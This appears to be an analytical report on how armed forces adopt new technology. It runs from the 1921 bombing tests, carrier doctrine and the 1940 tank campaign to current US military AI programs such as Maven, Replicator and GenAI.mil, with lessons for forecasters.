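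*The Naval Bombing Experiments* (Johnson, 1921), written by the Navy captain who had commanded the Atlantic Fleet's aircraft during the tests, reports that pilots dropped 57 bombs of up to 1,000 pounds over two days. Sixteen hit the ship and did little vital damage, although near misses opened leaks below the waterline. The pilots then dropped seven 2,000-pound bombs. All missed, but three exploded in the water close enough to damage the hull badly. Mitchell had wanted near misses, because an underwater explosion does more harm to a hull than one on deck.

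The conditions made the pilots' job much easier than it would have been in battle. The ship lay at anchor with no crew to repair damage, no anti-aircraft fire and no fighters to protect it. A line of destroyers guided the pilots to the target, and they bombed from low altitude in good summer weather. But the rules barred Mitchell from using torpedoes and limited him to two hits with his heaviest bombs. He also pointed out that a battleship loaded for war might have suffered further explosions on board.

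A more realistic test in the same series disappointed the spectators. Thirteen Navy seaplanes had to find the old battleship Iowa, which was moving under radio control somewhere 50 to 100 miles offshore, and attack it from twice the usual height. They found it, but only two of their 80 dummy bombs hit. Johnson calculated that 15 would have hit a ship the size of the Ostfriesland, and near misses with live bombs might have done further damage. The Navy learned more about searching, navigation and radio from the Iowa test, but there were no explosions and the ship did not sink.

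Mitchell told Congress that the tests had shown "beyond a doubt" that enough bombers could defend the country against invasion by sea. General John Pershing, the Army's most senior officer, hoped nobody would treat attacks on obsolete ships as proof that bombs could sink modern ones. A joint Army and Navy board called the battleship "still the backbone of the fleet," as quoted by 19FortyFive. The New Zealand Times' *Battleship Supreme* (1921) reported that the same board considered developing air services essential. According to Time, a later Navy board argued that pilots flying high enough to avoid anti-aircraft fire would seldom hit a ship, and that bombs dropped from lower down could not pierce modern deck armor.

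Both sides had a stake in how they interpreted the sinking. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Battleship Trials* explains that army airmen wanted to take over coastal defense from the Navy and first had to prove that an airplane could sink a battleship. The admirals had budgets and careers invested in battleships, so the two sides could accept every fact about the sinking and still disagree about what to buy.

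Johnson's article is the most useful to a forecaster because he listed what was still missing. He wrote that bombers flying from land could already sink ships 100 to 200 miles offshore, but the coast lacked airfields. Farther out, aircraft would need carriers, and the Navy had none. Only the lightest planes could land on a carrier, and those could not lift a bomb or torpedo heavy enough to hurt an armored ship. He concluded that ships far from shore were safe until heavy bombers could fly from carriers. He was too confident that a few fighters would protect a fleet from bombing, but he correctly identified several obstacles that sinking an anchored ship did not remove.

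The demonstration the skeptics had asked for came twenty years later, in December 1941, when land-based Japanese aircraft sank the British warships Prince of Wales and Repulse. Both ships were under way, fully crewed and firing back. The aircraft sank them mainly with torpedoes, which the 1921 rules had excluded.

### From a mock attack to a carrier fleet

The US Navy soon acquired an experimental carrier, the Langley, where Joseph Reeves worked out how to launch and recover aircraft much faster. Crews also began parking planes on the flight deck, so American carriers could take more aircraft than their hangars held. Naval Gazing (2025) contrasts this with British practice, which had developed around earlier, more fragile aircraft. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped most battleship building but allowed the United States to turn two unfinished battle cruisers into carriers, the Lexington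 and the Saratoga, which entered service in late 1927.

Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* describes how the Navy first used both in a large exercise, in January 1929. Reeves, by then an admiral, had to attack the Panama Canal. The fleet could not afford enough fuel to send its destroyers on a long indirect route, so he proposed a fast approach with only the Saratoga and one cruiser. Before dawn on January 26, the Saratoga began launching about 70 aircraft from 140 miles away. The attack surprised the defenders. Navy fighters drove off the few Army fighters on patrol, the aircraft reached the canal's locks at about seven o'clock, and the umpires declared the locks destroyed.

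The same exercise also gave critics of carriers evidence. Soon after the launch, battleships found the Saratoga in fog and "sank" her, and then a submarine did too. A day earlier, other battleships had surprised the Lexington at a range of 15 miles. The umpires should have ruled her sunk, but they ruled her only heavily damaged to keep her in the exercise. Admiral William Pratt thought crippling the canal was worth losing a carrier. Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the whole fleet, worried about how much danger the carriers had faced. An officer could in good faith have used the exercise to argue for building the fleet around carriers or for keeping them behind the battleships.

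The Navy mostly kept its aircraft carriers in a supporting role. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) reports that it had seven carriers before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and had exercised with them extensively, including a mock air attack on Pearl Harbor in 1932. It still planned for a decisive battle between lines of battleships. In 1939 Admiral Ernest King, himself an aviator, advised against using carriers for sustained attacks. Like the insurer whose adjusters approve the system's drafts, the Navy used the new technology routinely without redesigning its organization.

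Jones attributes the delay to the officers' circumstances rather than to stupidity. They had limited money, little evidence about the next war and a fleet that had to be ready in the meantime. A wrong bet on carriers might have lost a war. Aircraft were also improving quickly, so a doctrine that suited the planes of 1929 might have been out of date by 1935.

The attack on Pearl Harbor put most of the Pacific battleships out of action, which left the carriers as the Navy's main means of attack. The Navy's first carrier battles showed how unprepared it was. At Midway in June 1942, American pilots won a decisive victory despite poor coordination between squadrons, weak fighter protection and confused command. In the fighting around Guadalcanal later that year, carriers operated alone or in loose pairs, without standard formations or a reliable way to direct their fighters by radio. The Navy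 lost the Wasp and the Hornet, and the Enterprise suffered heavy damage. The Enterprise's captain wrote that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine."

The staff issued studies of these failures in March 1943. A new manual followed in the middle of the year. Its common procedures let commanders combine carriers that had never worked together. Better radios, radar displays and special rooms for tracking aircraft made it possible to direct many fighters at once. By early 1944, Task Force 58, a force of several carrier groups, could send a continuous flow of aircraft against a target. Japan had started the war with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots, but it trained too few replacements and was slower to change its methods.

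After the 1921 bombing test on the Ostfriesland, the US Navy took about six years to get large carriers, less than eight to stage a convincing mock attack, and more than 22 to build a force organized around carriers. Conservative admirals weren't the only cause of the delay, because much of that time went into developing aircraft, ships and radar that didn't exist in 1921. Once the war began, the last step took only about two years. To predict when the change would happen, a forecaster would have needed to know when the war would start, and couldn't have learned that from a bombing test.

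### Who had the tanks in 1940, and who had the doctrine?

When Germany invaded France in May 1940, it attacked with about 2,400 tanks, and France alone had about 3,250 facing them. Only about a tenth of German divisions were fully motorized, and most of the army walked and used horses to pull its supplies. Historian Karl-Heinz Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, first published in German in 1995, corrected much of the popular account, in which the Germans had masses of modern tanks and a doctrine called blitzkrieg, or lightning war, while the French prepared to refight the First World War.

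| | Equipment | Organization and doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| France | More tanks than Germany, many with thicker armor and better guns; many lacked radios | Infantry support battalions, mechanized cavalry divisions and new armored divisions; attacks in stages under central control |
| Germany | Mostly light tanks, nearly all with at least a radio receiver; bombers available to support an advance | Ten armored divisions combining tanks with infantry, artillery and engineers; commanders led from near the front |
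| United States | Few modern tanks; heavy bombers under development | Tanks split between infantry and cavalry; airmen preparing to bomb enemy industry |

*The Seeds of Disaster* (1985), by the historian Robert Doughty, describes the French army's doctrine, which its officers called the methodical battle. Artillery would bombard the enemy, infantry and tanks would advance a limited distance, and the guns would move up before the next advance. This was a reasonable response to the slaughter of 1914–18, and it suited an army of reservists with short training. But it needed time, and it worked badly once German units moved faster than orders could travel through the French chain of command.

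France kept some of its tanks together in mechanized units instead of scattering them all among the infantry. At Hannut in Belgium, French mechanized cavalry held up two German armored divisions for about two days. But the French command had sent its best mobile forces north, and the main German attack came through the Ardennes forest behind them. France therefore lost partly because it put its army in the wrong place, a mistake that better tank doctrine would not have prevented.

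Frieser also doubts that the Germans had a finished doctrine of lightning war. They had long given junior commanders a goal and let them choose the method, and they had put radios and tanks into units that could fight this way. The plan for 1940 was a gamble that many German generals disliked. After crossing the river Meuse, General Heinz Guderian advanced his tanks farther and faster than his superiors wanted, and they ordered him to stop more than once. Even the German high command learned from the campaign what its own force could do.

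In War on the Rocks' *An Army Caught in the Middle*, retired army colonel David Johnson describes how the US infantry treated the tank as a support weapon, while cavalry officers saw it as a kind of iron horse. The last chief of cavalry proposed carrying horses to the battlefield on trailers. The army had owned tanks for two decades when the fall of France in 1940 persuaded General George Marshall to create a single Armored Force, which he did within weeks, over the objections of both branches.

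Even after the U.S. Army had bought tanks and created a new force for them, it kept old assumptions about how to use them. Planners decided that tanks would raid the enemy's rear, while fast, thinly armored tank destroyers dealt with enemy tanks. Exercises seemed to support this plan. After maneuvers in November 1941, General Lesley McNair reported that anti-tank guns had accounted for 91 percent of the tanks "destroyed," but the rules had strongly favored the guns. In Europe, American tanks had to fight German ones anyway, and one American army group lost about 4,000 tanks in the eleven months after D-Day.

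In 1990, Iraq's tanks, attack helicopters, night-vision equipment and missiles misled many analysts into predicting heavy allied casualties in a ground war. In *Predicting Military Innovation*, Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999) attribute Iraq's poor performance to weak doctrine, tactics, intelligence, night training and maintenance. To judge whether a military will change how it fights, they suggest looking for a serious outside threat, a cohesive society, senior officers who champion new methods and career paths that reward reformers. They draw on three case studies and claim only that these signs make change more likely, not that they show when it will happen.

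### Money and organizational capital

The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a more general account, which he calls adoption-capacity theory, in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power* sets out the theory's two main variables. Financial intensity is how much money an innovation requires. Organizational capital is the capacity to change recruitment, training and operations, and innovations differ in how much of it they require. A state or group's adoption capacity is how much money and organizational capital it can supply.

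High costs slow the spread of an innovation and favor rich states. The need for major organizational change also slows it, but favors young or flexible organizations, which have fewer established routines to give up. An innovation should spread quickly if it is cheap and requires little organizational change. When it is expensive and requires major change, few states will adopt it, and the others will look for a cheap way to counter it or an ally that already has it.

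| Innovation | Money needed | Organizational change needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleships | High | Greatest for navies with a large older fleet | Germany gained on Britain after starting behind |
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Most navies turned to submarines, missiles or an American alliance |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high, then falling | Low | Major powers adopted first; poorer states could follow as knowledge spread |
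| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Younger groups adopted it; many established ones did not |

Suicide bombing matters to the theory because almost any armed group could afford it, so the main obstacle was organizational. Horowitz notes in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* that it required groups to recruit and train people differently. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque group ETA had long experience of other methods and did not adopt it. Al-Qaeda had no such history, but it still needed more than money, weapons and willing members, so it sent members to learn from Hezbollah in Lebanon before the embassy bombings of 1998.

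To test the theory, Horowitz had to measure organizational capital. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, he looked at how broadly a military defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has been since its last change of regime or major defeat. He estimated how much organizational capital an innovation requires by looking at the first organization to adopt it. That may work for a historian, but a forecaster has no first adopter to measure until someone has used the weapon successfully.

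### Unable or unwilling?

The measure of age drew the sharpest criticism. *The spread of military innovations* (Gilli and Gilli, 2014) reexamined the 233 terrorist groups in Horowitz's data, 41 of which had adopted suicide bombing. Horowitz had counted each group's age from its founding to 2006, even if it had disbanded long before. A group that lasted only one year was therefore counted as 23 years old if it was founded in 1983, but 1 year old if it was founded in 2005. Eighteen of the 41 adopters were founded after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and may have adopted suicide bombing mainly because it had become famous, rather than because they were young.

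The critics proposed measuring flexibility by size instead, since much of the business research that Horowitz drew on concerns large companies. They also objected that he had assumed every group wanted the innovation. A group with no use for it might not adopt it even if it could. As a rough measure of how much a group needed new tactics, they used the number of armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in the opposing army. When they included this measure, the effect of age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine calculations.

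Horowitz replied in January 2015, and Gilli and Gilli (2015) go through his points one by one in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*. Horowitz said that his theory never depended on size, and that what matters is whether a group was founded before or after suicide attacks first appeared in 1981. He ran new tests that took account of when groups stopped operating and left out those that ended before 1987. He also argued that the critics' count of armored vehicles was a poor measure of how hard targets were to reach, because most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as bases and police stations, and that the vehicle data ended in 2001.

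Gilli and Gilli conceded that their measure was imperfect but answered that an army with more armored vehicles probably also guards its bases better. Horowitz's reply doesn't resolve their main objection, because comparing groups founded before and after 1981 still can't separate flexibility from the influence of famous examples. Neither side has a good direct measure of organizational capital. Gilli and Gilli accept that organizational obstacles matter for other innovations, including drones, so the dispute casts more doubt on one test of the theory than on the idea behind it.

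A forecaster faces the same ambiguity with companies. A firm that has not adopted AI may be unable to reorganize, or it may have reviewed its work and found little use for AI. Better staff training might lead the first firm to adopt AI within a year but have no effect on the second.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Britain had an early lead in aircraft carriers, but Jones reports that the Royal Navy was slower than the American and Japanese navies to adapt its command structure and doctrine to them. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues that the advantage from general-purpose technologies goes to the country that spreads them most widely across its economy. Many other accounts of national power focus on which country invents the most important technologies and dominates the newest industries.

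Ding's explanation is mostly about skills. Adapting a technology such as machine tools or electricity to many industries takes many competent engineers. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry and had many of the best scientists, but the United States trained far more ordinary mechanical engineers, and its factories made wider use of machine tools and interchangeable parts. Ding thinks this explains America's rise better than any lead in invention.

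*Engines of Power* (2023), which Ding wrote with Allan Dafoe, extends the argument to armed forces, using electricity as the main case. Electricity affected military power over a long period, through many indirect uses such as communications and industrial production. If Ding and Dafoe are right, a count of impressive military prototypes is a poor measure of future strength. But unlike a technology that works by improving everything else, a specialized weapon can matter as soon as a few units have it. In 1945, the United States gained an enormous military advantage from a handful of atomic bombs, without spreading nuclear technology through its economy or even through most of its armed forces.

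### Why do armed forces also expect too much?

Armed forces have been slow to change, yet they also have a long record of excessive enthusiasm for new technology. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026, *Texas National Security Review*) describes American examples. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army said all the major engineering problems of a missile defense system had been solved. A later version opened at one site in 1975 and closed within months. The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on the rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force. Test shots were impressive, but the barrels wore out quickly and ships lacked the electrical power to fire it often. The Navy canceled it in 2021.

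Lin's explanation is partly psychological. People planning a project tend to imagine it going well and ignore how long similar ones took. They also judge by the evidence in front of them. Officials briefed on a missile interceptor will hear about the tests it passed, but may not hear about decoys that nobody has tried. Lin adds that a program seldom starts without some encouraging result, so early evidence is nearly always available and usually positive. A successful demonstration is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because officials would probably never have heard of the project without one.

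American military culture also encourages optimism. Soldiers learn to complete the mission whatever the obstacles, an admirable attitude in battle that doesn't help when estimating costs. The Army spent at least $19 billion on its Future Combat Systems, a family of networked vehicles and sensors, before canceling the program. A RAND Corporation review found that managers had felt they needed to stay positive and not dwell on problems.

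A program manager who admits to serious trouble may lose the budget to a rival, and the services compete with one another as well as with foreign enemies. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an optimistic official believes the forecast or only needs others to believe it. Lin also describes the mistaken belief that one new weapon will bring a lasting advantage. In the early 1970s, American officials expected to keep their lead in missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads, but the Soviet Union soon built its own, which were larger and could carry more warheads.

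Lin's list can't show how often military optimism is wrong, because he chose cases to illustrate it. His own counterexample is GPS, the satellite navigation system. Government auditors criticized the project in 1977 because its future users had not formally shown that they needed it. At the start of the Gulf War in 1991, a portable receiver weighed eight kilograms. American forces now depend on GPS so heavily that they worry about losing it. A general rule of skepticism would have led someone in 1977 to badly misjudge the next forty years of GPS, although it would have held for the first ten.

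An armed force can be eager to buy a new weapon and still be slow to change how it fights, because these are separate decisions. It can buy the weapon without closing a branch, ending anyone's career or giving up a mission, but changing doctrine may require all three. The enthusiasm is mostly for the purchase, and resistance comes later, when the weapon arrives and somebody has to reorganize around it.

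### Bombers without escorts

Sometimes armed forces would have been right to resist a new way of fighting. Between the world wars, American airmen organized themselves around the idea that formations of heavy bombers could fly deep into enemy territory by day, defend themselves with their own guns and destroy the factories the enemy's economy depended on. The idea also supported their case for an independent air force. They neglected support for ground troops and did little to develop a long-range escort fighter. In 1941, according to War on the Rocks, air staff officers told President Roosevelt that if the air offensive succeeded, "a land offensive may not be necessary."

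Crews had practiced largely in clear weather and without enemy fire, but over Germany they met cloud, anti-aircraft guns and fighters. On October 14, 1943, the US Eighth Air Force sent 291 bombers to attack the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, beyond the range of its escort fighters, and lost 60 of them. Crews at that time had to complete 25 missions. If 5 percent of bombers are lost on each mission, about 28 percent of crews finish (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). At 20 percent, roughly the loss rate that day, fewer than one crew in 200 would finish (0.8²⁵ ≈ 0.004). Commanders stopped sending unescorted bombers deep into Germany.

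Bombing was also less accurate than expected. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey found that only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets had landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The Army made a similar bet in the 1950s, when it reorganized its divisions for a nuclear battlefield, but it abandoned the new structure within a few years.

The bombers did much better in 1944, once long-range P-51 fighters could escort them. They helped break the German fighter force and severely cut Germany's fuel production, although the Allies still needed a land offensive to win. The airmen had been partly right about what heavy bombers could do, but they had reorganized before the escort fighter they needed was ready. An officer who argued for waiting in 1938 would have looked much like the chief of cavalry with his horse trailers, and it would have taken a war to show whose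 caution was justified.

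## What slows AI in armed forces today, and what speeds it up?

American officers can now test their ideas about drones and AI by studying the fighting in Ukraine and Iran, but good evidence from combat doesn't always change how a force works. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes eight kinds of obstacle. Its main case is autonomous drones, which can navigate, make decisions and carry out operations without human control.

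Steckler served as an Army aviation officer and interviewed people from the Defense Department, the Ukrainian armed forces, defense companies and universities. He therefore knows some things that official accounts left out about what happened inside units. But he chose his cases to illustrate obstacles, and some of his interviewees worked on programs that had disappointed them, so his paper is better evidence of how military programs stall than of how often they stall.

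### Helicopters and drones

In 2006 the Army paired Apache attack helicopters in Iraq with drones from a unit called Task Force ODIN. The colonel who commanded the aviation brigade said missions succeeded 80 percent of the time when the aircraft worked separately and up to 95 percent when they worked together. The task force chose aircraft to suit each mission, tried new methods and constantly upgraded its equipment.

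From 2014 the Army put Apache helicopters and Shadow drones under one command as a stopgap while it retired its old scout helicopters. The Shadow was familiar, and its manufacturer had designed it to work with the Apache. Infantry brigades had valued it for surveillance, but it took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could. Apache crews were already busy, and now also had to deal with a troublesome link to the drone. One officer said the aim was to give drone operators a "gun pilot mentality," but the Army did not ask how the pilots should work differently.

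Some units left their Shadow drones behind when they deployed to combat. The Army still kept the pairing until 2025, and in 2024 it was publishing papers praising it, months after announcing that it would end the program. In 2021 it had named Steckler's squadron the top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Officers had little reason to report that it wasn't working. An outsider who counted the squadrons with Shadows would have concluded that the Army was adopting drones successfully.

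Organization was only part of the problem, because the Shadow was an aging drone in a role that didn't suit it. But the success in Iraq had depended on a flexible unit as well as the aircraft, and the Army copied only the pairing.

### Replicator

In 2023 the Biden administration started the Replicator program to deliver "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small drones that explode on their targets and cost about $100,000 each. Most of the expendable drones used in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

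*Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* (Stiles and Netessine, 2025) puts Replicator's funding for 2025 at about $500 million. That would buy 5,000 Switchblades if the program had no other costs, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a large part of the problem. To save time, the program's leaders had not asked for a separate budget, so the money came through the Army, Navy and other services, which made the team use their existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the aircraft, and separate offices then managed the Switchblade and its warhead. American industry also had little capacity to build drones in large numbers.

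The Pentagon sent out Replicator's drones without new doctrine or changes to the units that received them. If Replicator had met its target, soldiers would have received thousands of drones with no guidance on how to fight with them. Deliveries would have been hard to forecast, and even an accurate forecast of them would have been a poor predictor of military change.

### Maven

Maven, built by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. The Pentagon has been developing it since 2017. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said staff had processed fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven's image recognition and 1,000 a day with it. The figure rose to 5,000 after Anthropic's language model Claude was added.

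American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Staff may process many targets that commanders never attack, but the gap between the number processed and the number struck suggests that something else limited strikes, such as aircraft, munitions, approvals or the supply of worthwhile targets. Suppose identifying a target takes five of the ten hours between first noticing it and striking it. If AI makes identification fifty times faster, the whole process still takes 5.1 hours, which is not quite twice as fast as before.

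Steckler argues that Maven greatly increased the speed and scale of the airstrikes but brought no strategic success and did not change how the United States fights. Strategic success is a harsh test for targeting software, because a bombing campaign can fail for reasons unrelated to how quickly staff find targets. His claim about how the United States fights is more convincing, because the country had bombed on a large scale many times before and Maven helped it do so faster.

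Pentagon officials describe a deeper change. Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that operational staff take the new tools and rebuild their own process around them. He also said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

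Stanley is promoting his own program, but the Pentagon has clearly adopted Maven, and targeting staff have probably redesigned some of their work. The redesign hasn't spread much beyond targeting. Stanley told the same audience that the department was good at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains and logistics, as it would need to for a war lasting 90 or 180 days.

### Can a defense secretary order redesign?

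The Pentagon's leaders know the difference between adding AI to existing work and redesigning the work. In a January strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" force. He asked leaders to rebuild each process as they would have designed it if today's AI had existed at the time. He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, and he threatened the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

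The most visible result so far is wider access. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff commercial AI models for office work. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million staff had used it by September 2026, and that about 500,000 seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. At the start of 2025, only about 80,000 had ever used generative AI in the department.

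The user counts are not very reliable. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported nearly the same total at the beginning of July as the September figure, which would mean growth stopped over the summer. But a day after the September figure came out, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more users in a single week than the other official had given as the total to date. One official may have used an old figure, or the two may have counted differently.

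In August 2025 Stiles and Netessine expected the rollout of generative AI across the department to take years, but more than half the staff had tried it within seven months of the launch. Their forecast may still prove right about redesigning work. In September Stanley said the department was looking at how to fit AI agents into its workflows, although staff had already built 100,000 of them. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that a special team is reworking procedures with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. Stiles and Netessine also estimated that generative AI could raise output per hour of work by as much as 17 percent, but they calculated this from outside data and did not measure any gain.

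Security approval took longer than expected, despite orders from the top. Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, reported OpenAI's June prediction that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil in "early July." It arrived on August 31 after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. The two-month delay was short by military standards but twice the time Hegseth had allowed for putting a new model into use.

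Hegseth also wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use each system and how much it helps their missions. Usage is far easier to measure than how much a system helps. If commanders learn that high usage brings money, they may report high usage whether or not the system is helping, much as the Army's aviation units reported their commitment to the Shadow.

Frequent reorganization may also slow the work. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office, which had reported to the department's top leaders, into the research branch. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) warned that this would make AI look like an experiment and add layers of approval. Plumb had run the office, so she had reason to defend its status. In November 2026 the office became the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization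 linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website then named only two leaders and that spokespersons would not confirm who was in charge of Maven. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* (Sweeney, 2025) recommends that the Air Force have a senior AI leader who stays six to ten years, along with engineers who work inside ordinary units and see which tasks waste people's time.

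### What money and orders can remove

Steckler's eight barriers overlap, and most take more than one remedy to remove. The table groups each one under the remedy that would probably help most.

| Barrier | What would help most | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic processes | Orders to simplify purchasing | Staff have to learn new roles, and the department lost about 8 percent of its civilians in 2025 |
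| Political obstacles | Laws and stable budgets from Congress | Lawmakers protect jobs and old equipment in their districts |
| Human oversight | Orders that let lower ranks or machines decide more | The law of war still applies, and someone must be accountable |
| Testing | Money for staff, ranges and simulators | Realistic trials of complex systems take months or years |
| Industrial capacity | Money for factories | Batteries, rare earths and basic chips come largely from China |
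| Technical problems | Money for research | Small drones can carry little computing power, and enemies try to fool them |
| Culture | Time, and promotions that reward candor | Senior officers built their careers on older equipment |
| Integration into units | Time for training, doctrine and supply | Each new model of drone adds to the work |

Orders change rules fastest when the Pentagon made those rules itself. It has merged purchasing offices so that one executive now controls a whole group of related weapons, and it has abolished a notoriously slow process for defining what the military needs. In November Hegseth issued guidance to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). But the slow process was also how companies learned what to build, and a single office does not guarantee speed.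 The F-35 fighter program has had one since 2001 and still ran more than a decade late.

Military orders have little influence over outsiders such as suppliers and Congress. Google left Maven after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model had contributed to Maven's latest increase in speed, disagreed over the use of AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Congress has refused for more than a decade to let the Air Force retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on something better suited to facing modern air defenses.

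Money takes longer to have an effect. The Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data center, so it has asked for $4.2 billion for secure computing. Congress had not approved the request by August, and the buildings would take years to construct. Labor costs are another problem. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer told Steckler that its average worker earns about $500 a month, roughly a tenth of what a comparable American earns.

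The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, was funded and urgently requested. The Navy awarded the contract in 2012, and the aircraft flew the following year. It wasn't cleared for operations until 2019, and the Navy decided to get rid of it in 2024. Someone who saw the first flight could reasonably have expected it to enter service several years earlier than it did.

### Where adoption was fast

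Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and now takes as little as two weeks. The drones are cheap and varied, and soldiers find out quickly whether one works. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler.

The benefit of AI on these drones is also large and easy to see. Russian jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. A $300 module lets the drone continue toward the target the pilot has already chosen. A 2025 report that Steckler cites found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, getting 100 drones to their targets takes about 667 launches without AI and 133 with it. If a plain drone costs $700, the total cost falls from about $467,000 to $133,000, including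 the modules. Many of the drones that reach their targets still miss, because precision remains low.

The module is a better drone part that requires little organizational change, and most of Ukraine's fast AI adoption so far has been of this kind. The pilot, the unit and the mission stay the same, and the drone gets through more often. Full autonomy would change all three, and Ukraine has not adopted it at scale, because people still outperform the machines. The country trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

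Ukraine did reorganize around drones in general, with more than thirty training centers and about 9,000 drones launched each day. But its senior leaders at first dismissed small piloted drones, and later drones guided by fiber-optic cable, as too primitive. The leaders relented when front-line units demanded these drones, and by then Russia had gained an early advantage.

The American example is LUCAS, a cheap attack drone. SpektreWorks, a firm that may have had as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and less than a year later American forces were using the drone in combat against Iran. SpektreWorks had copied the design from Iran's own Shahed drone, which Russia had already used in huge numbers. LUCAS is a poor guide to how long an original weapon would take, because the firm didn't have to find out whether such a weapon was useful and American forces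 already knew how an enemy used it. It is also unclear how many the firm can build.

The Pentagon has moved quickly on software as well. Plumb and Horowitz describe CJADC2, a program to connect data and decisions across the services. It went from widespread criticism to a usable first version in 18 months, and to worldwide use six months after that. They credit the speed to changing the technology and the work process together, with military staff, engineers and senior leaders involved. Plumb's office led the program, so she is partly assessing her own work. Still, the case suggests that organizations can redesign work as they develop the technology, rather than years later, if the same people work on both from the start.

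### What does war change?

The timing of Maven's growth in users suggests that the Iran war increased its adoption more than any memo did. Steckler expects a total war against a country such as China to remove political obstacles first, because Congress would stop arguing over individual budget lines. Purchasing rules would loosen next. Resistance within military culture would last a while longer, as it did in Ukraine, then fade as the harm from keeping the old methods became obvious. The US Navy likewise kept its carriers in a supporting role through almost two decades of peace, then reorganized the fleet around them after about two years of war.

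A war would do less to relieve physical shortages or speed up training. Ukraine has worked for years to replace Chinese drone parts and still depends on them. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send it F-16 fighters, a proven aircraft, but the first ones arrived only in August 2024, and Ukraine took several more months to fly them consistently. Soldiers there say a new drone pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective.

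Smaller wars put less pressure on armed forces to change. The United States fought in Iraq and Afghanistan for several years before the Army and Marine Corps began serious work on new doctrine for fighting insurgents. Troops urgently requested vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, but delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. Officers were under fire in both wars, but the survival of the United States was never at stake. A forecaster who expects war to speed up military AI therefore has to predict both when a war will start and what kind of war it will be.

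Urgency can also put bad equipment into service. The B-29 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and engine problems destroyed more of the planes than enemy fire did. In Vietnam, the marines' new M-16 rifles often failed.

### Why keep testing and human oversight?

In his January memo, Hegseth listed testing among the "blockers" to eliminate and wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment," meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. The Pentagon had already cut the staff of its central testing office by nearly 74 percent in May 2025. The argument for speed is strong in a war for survival, because soldiers also die while they wait for equipment, and Ukraine has shown that troops can test a cheap drone by using it.

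That method works badly for an expensive system, or one whose failures are rare and deadly, and it can also slow adoption. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, the captain of an American warship was unsure about relying on an AI update in combat and put off installing it. Better testing and training beforehand might have removed the doubt. The Pentagon bought the Switchblade quickly for Replicator, but early testing had not prepared it for electronic warfare as intense as Ukraine's. Steckler wants more testers, more ranges where units can crash drones, and staff whose job is to attack AI systems as an enemy would.

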